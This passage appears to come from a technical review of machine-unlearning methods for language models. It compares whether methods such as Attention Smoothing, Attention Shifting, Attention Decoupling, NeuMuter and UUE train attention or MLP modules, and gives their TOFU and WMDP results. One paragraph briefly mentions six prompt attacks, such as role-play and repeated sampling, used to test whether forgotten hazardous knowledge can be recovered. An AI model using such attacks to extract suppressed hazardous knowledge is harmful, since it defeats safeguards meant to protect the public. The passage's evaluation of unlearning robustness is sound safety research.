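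The other two designs use realistic models but force the facts into chosen weights. They show that almost any sufficiently large set of weights can store facts, but not where pretraining would put them. *LACUNA* needed 5% of the weights for each group because its models did not memorize enough with 1% or 2%, and they memorized more when training could change any weight. Its text and questions about invented people came to 3.4 billion tokens, or nearly three million per person. This makes the invented people very different targets from a private individual whose phone number appears on a few web pages.

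The two designs also differ in how much the forget and retain sets share weights, which may explain why knowing the location seemed to help in only one of them. In *LACUNA*, the people to forget and the people to keep had separate weights, so training only the forget groups' weights protected the others almost automatically. Lee and colleagues first trained the retain set into all the weights, including the vectors that later stored the forget set. Changing those vectors could therefore damage retained facts as easily as changing any others.

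Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the effect of such overlap directly. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. For a share of training that ranged from none to all across the models, biology articles could update only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block. This restriction made the models' internal vectors for biology more distinct from those for other subjects.

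The researchers then unlearned biology with three methods that had no information about the special heads and neurons. At the same level of forgetting, the ordinary model had about four times as much damage as the models with the most distinct biology knowledge under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third. Pretrained facts usually lack this kind of separation, so tests on planted facts may understate the damage that unlearning does in practice.

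In these models, one attention head has as many weights as 64 MLP neurons (131,072), which would allow a fair test of MLPs against attention. Researchers could route biology only into the heads of one model and only into the neurons of another, then unlearn it in each model by training either kind of module, and try to restore it by retraining. If it matters where knowledge is stored, the forgetting should last longest when unlearning trains the modules that hold the knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues always routed biology into both together, and none of the other studies ran this test either.

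## Unlearning methods designed around attention or around MLPs

Many unlearning methods focus on either attention or MLPs. A successful method shows what changing that kind of module can achieve, but its developers rarely try the same idea on the other kind. Readers can also easily mistake which part of the model a method changes, because the loss may be defined on one part while training updates another.

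### Imitating a model with flattened attention

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Un-learning*, train a model to imitate a copy of itself with blurred attention. The copy has the same weights, but it divides every attention score by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$a_{ij}(\tau) = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\tau\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

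This spreads each head's attention more evenly over the earlier tokens. The researchers used $\tau = 2.3$ for TOFU. If a head had given one token 90% of its attention and split the rest equally among 100 others, that token would now get 16%.

Flattening harms facts more than grammar. As the temperature rises, the copy's probabilities drop much faster for words that carry an answer's facts than for words like "is" and "the". The researchers then train the original model, at its normal temperature, to match the copy's next-token probabilities on the forget set, adding a retain loss. Their proof that a suitable temperature exists assumes that facts disappear at a lower temperature than fluency does, which has to be checked by experiment.

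The main test of Attention Smoothing was to make Llama-2-7B forget 20 authors from the TOFU benchmark. Attention Smoothing scored 78.7 on a 100-point measure of forgetting, and NPO with a retain term scored 73.0. Model utility fell from 75.9 to 73.8 with Attention Smoothing and to 56.6 with NPO.

The loss is about attention, but it produces gradients for every trainable weight because it compares output probabilities. Zare Zade and colleagues report no frozen modules on TOFU. They trained with AdamW, so the MLPs may well have received around 67% of the squared change, the share expected from their size.

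Dividing every query matrix by 2.3 would reproduce the copy exactly, but it would also flatten attention on the retain set, which the retain loss discourages. Unlearning therefore requires a change that mainly affects the forget set, and this could come from the MLPs as easily as from attention.

In their other main experiment, the researchers trained only the MLPs in layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B and left the attention weights unchanged. The experiment used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The training aimed to make the residual stream at layer 7 match the flattened copy's on hazardous text. The researchers followed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a 2024 method that pushes internal vectors for hazardous text towards a random direction and trains MLP weights in only a few layers. They say they made this choice to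 save memory.

By training MLPs alone, a method named after attention lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 64.3% to 32.1%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.5%. RMU did about as well, with 31.2% on the biology questions and 57.0% on MMLU.

The flattened copies also provide some evidence about where recall happens. Flattening one layer at a time damaged factual recall most in layers 3 to 8. A copy with flattened attention in only layers 6 to 8 was nearly as good a model to imitate, with a forgetting score of 77.1 and a utility of 71.6. Zare Zade and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that shallow layers store facts. But flattening leaves every MLP weight unchanged, so under the storage-and-transfer account, the facts could still be in the early MLPs, with the lookup failing there because attention no longer combines the parts of a name properly.

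### Suppressing attention to particular words

Attention Shifting, the 2025 method from *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, acts on attention patterns directly and trains only adapters inside attention. On TOFU, it first uses a part-of-speech tagger to pick out content words such as names, nouns and verbs. It then computes a target pattern for every head, in which these words receive much less attention:

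$$\hat a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,(1-\lambda f_j)}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,(1-\lambda f_k)}.$$

Here $f_j$ is 1 for a content word and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.99 in the main experiments. If a head gave 80% of its attention to one name and 20% to function words, the name's share would drop to about 4%. One loss pulls the model's attention on the forget set towards these targets. Another slightly strengthens attention to important words in retained text.

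With five TOFU authors to forget, Attention Shifting and gradient difference reduced the overlap with the original answers to 0.16 and 0.15. Attention Shifting did less damage, with 76% accuracy on other invented authors and 80% on general knowledge, compared with 68% and 67% for gradient difference. Its forget quality was lower, at 0.17 against 0.34. This may be partly because it makes the model give answers like "Nobody knows", whereas a model that had never seen the authors would make something up.

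The adapters' position within attention mattered a great deal:

| Adapter position | Change in accuracy on target facts | Change in accuracy on retained facts |
|---|---|---|
| After the query and key matrices | −98.8% | −1.6% |
| After the value matrix | −97.9% | −1.8% |
| After the output matrix | −58.2% | −20.4% |

This differs from the 2025 comparison by Sondej and colleagues, in which training the query or key matrices did too much damage and the output matrix was a possible target. Which matrices are best to train seems to depend on the loss. A loss on attention patterns trains the query and key adapters directly, while losses computed from answers reach those matrices only through the softmax.

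The success of the value adapters is more surprising. A block's value matrix does not affect that block's attention pattern, so a value adapter can reduce the loss only by changing the residual stream that later blocks receive. An adapter on an MLP could do the same. The same loss could therefore have been used to train an MLP version of Attention Shifting, but the study compared only adapter positions within attention.

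The paper describes the result as suppression of behaviour and warns that traces may remain inside the model and that retraining could bring the facts back. The storage-and-transfer account predicts this for attention-only training.

### Weakening chosen links between tokens

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, object to suppressing a word everywhere, because the same word can be sensitive in one context and harmless in another. Their method, Attention Decoupling Unlearning, instead weakens attention between particular pairs of positions:

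1. It measures how far back each head looks on average. The 30% that look furthest back count as global heads, and the 30% that look back least count as local heads.
2. It finds positions where the local heads abruptly change how far back they look. The researchers take these as signs that the model is about to retrieve something.
3. It finds earlier sensitive tokens that the global heads keep attending to.
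4. It trains the model to reduce the global heads' attention from the positions in step 2 to the tokens in step 3.

Other parts of the loss preserve local attention and ordinary text prediction. The method trains only LoRA adapters on the attention query, key, value and output matrices in layers that contain global heads.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the method cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 71.9% to 27.3%, close to guessing, and MMLU from 68.2% to 62.8%. In the same comparison, RMU reached 39.6% on biology and 53.4% on MMLU. The attention loss accounts for only part of the method's effect. When the researchers trained only on the parts of the loss meant to preserve the model, average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions still fell from 58.6% to 47.8%, about a third of the drop to 27.7% under the full method. MMLU fell nearly as much as it did under the full method.

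Chen and colleagues then tested whether the chosen links caused the forgetting. When they copied what these links carried in the original model into the unlearned one, average accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 27.7% to 47.2%, recovering 63% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. Doing the same with an equal number of random links raised it only to 28.8%.

The changes to attention therefore account for much of the forgetting, although the copied activations may also have contained some of the answer. The researchers also tested six attacks, such as role-play and repeated sampling, and their method still had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared. All six attacks work through prompts, so they do not test resistance to retraining.

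### An attention matrix chosen for its size

A researcher may also choose attention without believing that it matters more for knowledge. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, wanted to suppress hazardous answers while leaving harmless answers on related topics unchanged. The method runs harmless questions through the model and records the vectors $h$ that enter a chosen weight matrix $W$. It finds the directions that account for 95% of their squared length and builds a projection $P$ that removes those directions. The update then has the form

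$$W' = W + P\,\Delta W.$$

If $h$ lies entirely within the protected directions, then $hP = 0$ and the matrix gives the same output as before. Training can therefore change the output only through the remaining directions.

Ronchetti compared two places to do this in four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The protected directions left 90.5% of the input dimensions free in the attention output matrix and 93.7% in the MLP's down matrix, so both had enough free dimensions. But the projection has as many rows and columns as the matrix has inputs, so it takes more memory for the down matrix. In Gemma-3-4B, the down matrix has 10,240 inputs and the attention output matrix has 2,048, so the down matrix's projection takes 25 times as much memory. Across the four models, Ronchetti gives a range of 4 to 25 times. Ronchetti also notes that attention's results enter the residual stream through the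 output matrix, but does not argue that hazardous knowledge is stored there.

Ronchetti then trained the output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. On a set of paired questions, Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, while it still answered every harmless counterpart. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. SmolLM3-3B hardly ever refused hazardous requests before or after the training. Ronchetti concludes that the training mostly steers a model towards refusals it could already produce, without erasing the facts. The storage-and-transfer account would predict this from changes to late attention, but changes to late MLPs might have had the same effect.

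Retraining the unlearned model on hazardous text for 100 steps did not raise its multiple-choice score. This is weak evidence that the method resists relearning, because before retraining the score was only about 1.2 percentage points below the original, or roughly 24 of 1,987 questions.

### Muting individual MLP neurons

NeuMuter, from Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, leaves all of a model's weights frozen. It gives each MLP neuron a factor $s_i$ between 0 and 1 that scales its output:

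$$\mathrm{MLP}'(x) = \sum_i s_i\, m_i\, v_i.$$

Training adjusts these factors to make the forget set's passages less likely, with a penalty that keeps the number of muted neurons small. To protect general language ability, it also preserves the model's predictions on passages in which another language model has replaced some of the words. The method then keeps the lowest factors, for about 1% of the neurons, and resets the rest to 1.

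Hou and colleagues describe this as lowering the coefficients. It is equally a way of shrinking the value vectors, because the factors are the same for every input and $(s_i m_i)v_i = m_i(s_i v_i)$. This differs from unlearning that lowers a coefficient only on the forget set's questions. When $s_i$ is zero, no prompt can restore that neuron's contribution, although other neurons may encode the same passage.

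The researchers tested NeuMuter mainly on GPT-Neo models that had memorized passages during pretraining. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, NeuMuter preserved the original score on dialogue tasks, while gradient ascent reduced that score by nearly 7%. But a method that switched off MLP neurons chosen by their gradients damaged the model more than any other method as the forget set grew, so targeting MLPs was not enough for success.

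The number of muted neurons was also a poor predictor of their effect. The mask selected more neurons in the early blocks, but in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, muting those in the first ten blocks reduced memorization by only 2.3%. Muting those in the later blocks as well brought the reduction to about 55%. The memorized text consisted of verbatim passages rather than facts about a subject, so the result is not direct evidence against fact lookup in early MLPs.

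Hou and colleagues chose MLPs because of Geva and colleagues' studies of MLPs as key-value memories. They list omitting attention as a limitation and suggest studying attention's role in memorization.

### An adapter after the MLP

In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for placing adapters directly after the MLPs in a model's middle blocks. Each adapter is a square matrix $U$ that multiplies the MLP's output $h$ before it enters the residual stream. $U$ starts as the identity matrix, so it initially leaves $h$ unchanged.

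For each forget-set token, their method, UUE, looks for a small addition $\delta$ to $h$ that would make the original answer more likely. It then solves for a $U$ that moves the MLP's output towards the opposite vector, $-(h+\delta)$. As in Ronchetti's method, a projection limits the update to directions that the retained data hardly use. Once the target vectors are known, an exact formula gives the update without gradient descent.

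Although the MLP itself stays frozen, the adapter has the same effect as changing its down matrix:

$$hU = \sum_i m_i\,(v_i U).$$

UUE transforms every value vector in the block but leaves that block's coefficients unchanged. Sondej and colleagues recommended against training the down matrix because doing so damages retained abilities. The projection may limit this damage but did not prevent it. On Zephyr-7B, UUE reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.5% to 37.0%, and accuracy on MMLU, with a focus on related topics, from 60.8% to 48.7%. RMU did worse on both in this comparison, with 40.9% on hazardous biology and 42.4% on MMLU, but was slightly better at forgetting cybersecurity.

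Wang and colleagues also moved the adapters to different blocks of Phi-1.5B, using two TOFU authors as the forget set. The scores measure overlap with the original answers:

| Blocks with adapters | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1–6 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 10–15 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 18–23 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The middle MLPs were clearly the best choice here, which fits the storage-and-transfer account better than an explanation based only on the last few MLPs. But the experiment did not place adapters after attention, where the middle blocks might also have been best.

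UUE also shows how to reduce the memory requirement that led Ronchetti to avoid MLPs. An adapter placed after the MLP works in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons. In Gemma-3-4B, its projection would need only about 1.6 times as much memory as the one for the attention output matrix. Researchers could therefore apply the same kind of protected update to either module with similar memory use and compare the results.

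### Why scores from different papers cannot rank the modules

The best attention method and the best MLP method can't be reliably compared across papers, because results for the same method vary too much. Zare Zade and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both ran RMU on Zephyr-7B. In the first paper, it reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to 31.2% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.5 points. In the second, it reduced hazardous biology accuracy only to 40.9% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 18.4 points. The second paper's focus on related MMLU topics may explain some of the extra damage, but not the weaker forgetting. The settings chosen for a baseline can evidently matter as much as the differences between methods.

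Methods compared within a paper can also differ in more than the module they train. Attention Decoupling, which trains attention, did better on Llama-3.1-8B than RMU, which trains MLPs, but the two methods also use different losses, which could explain the result. None of the comparisons here meets the requirements for a fair test of modules.

Sondej and colleagues have the best evidence for their choice of MLPs, because their 2025 comparison of individual matrices included attention. They did not repeat that comparison for their MLP-only methods, which they ran on much larger models.

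| Method | Modules trained | Stated reason for the choice | Other kind of module tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Smoothing on TOFU | No modules reported frozen | Recalling facts depends on precise attention | No separate runs |
| Attention Smoothing on WMDP | MLPs in layers 5–7 | Saves memory, following RMU | No |
| Attention Shifting | Adapters inside attention | Blocks the flow of memorized facts | No, only other positions in attention |
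| Attention Decoupling | LoRA on all four attention matrices | The model retrieves sensitive facts through particular attention links | No |
| Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning | Attention output matrices in the last quarter of layers | Lower cost, and direct access to the residual stream | Measured free dimensions in MLPs but did not train them |
| NeuMuter | Scaling factors on MLP neurons | MLPs store memorized text | No |
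| UUE | Adapters after middle MLPs | MLPs store facts | No |
| Sondej and colleagues' selective methods | MLPs | Simplicity, and MLPs as the main store of facts | Only in the earlier comparison, on smaller models |
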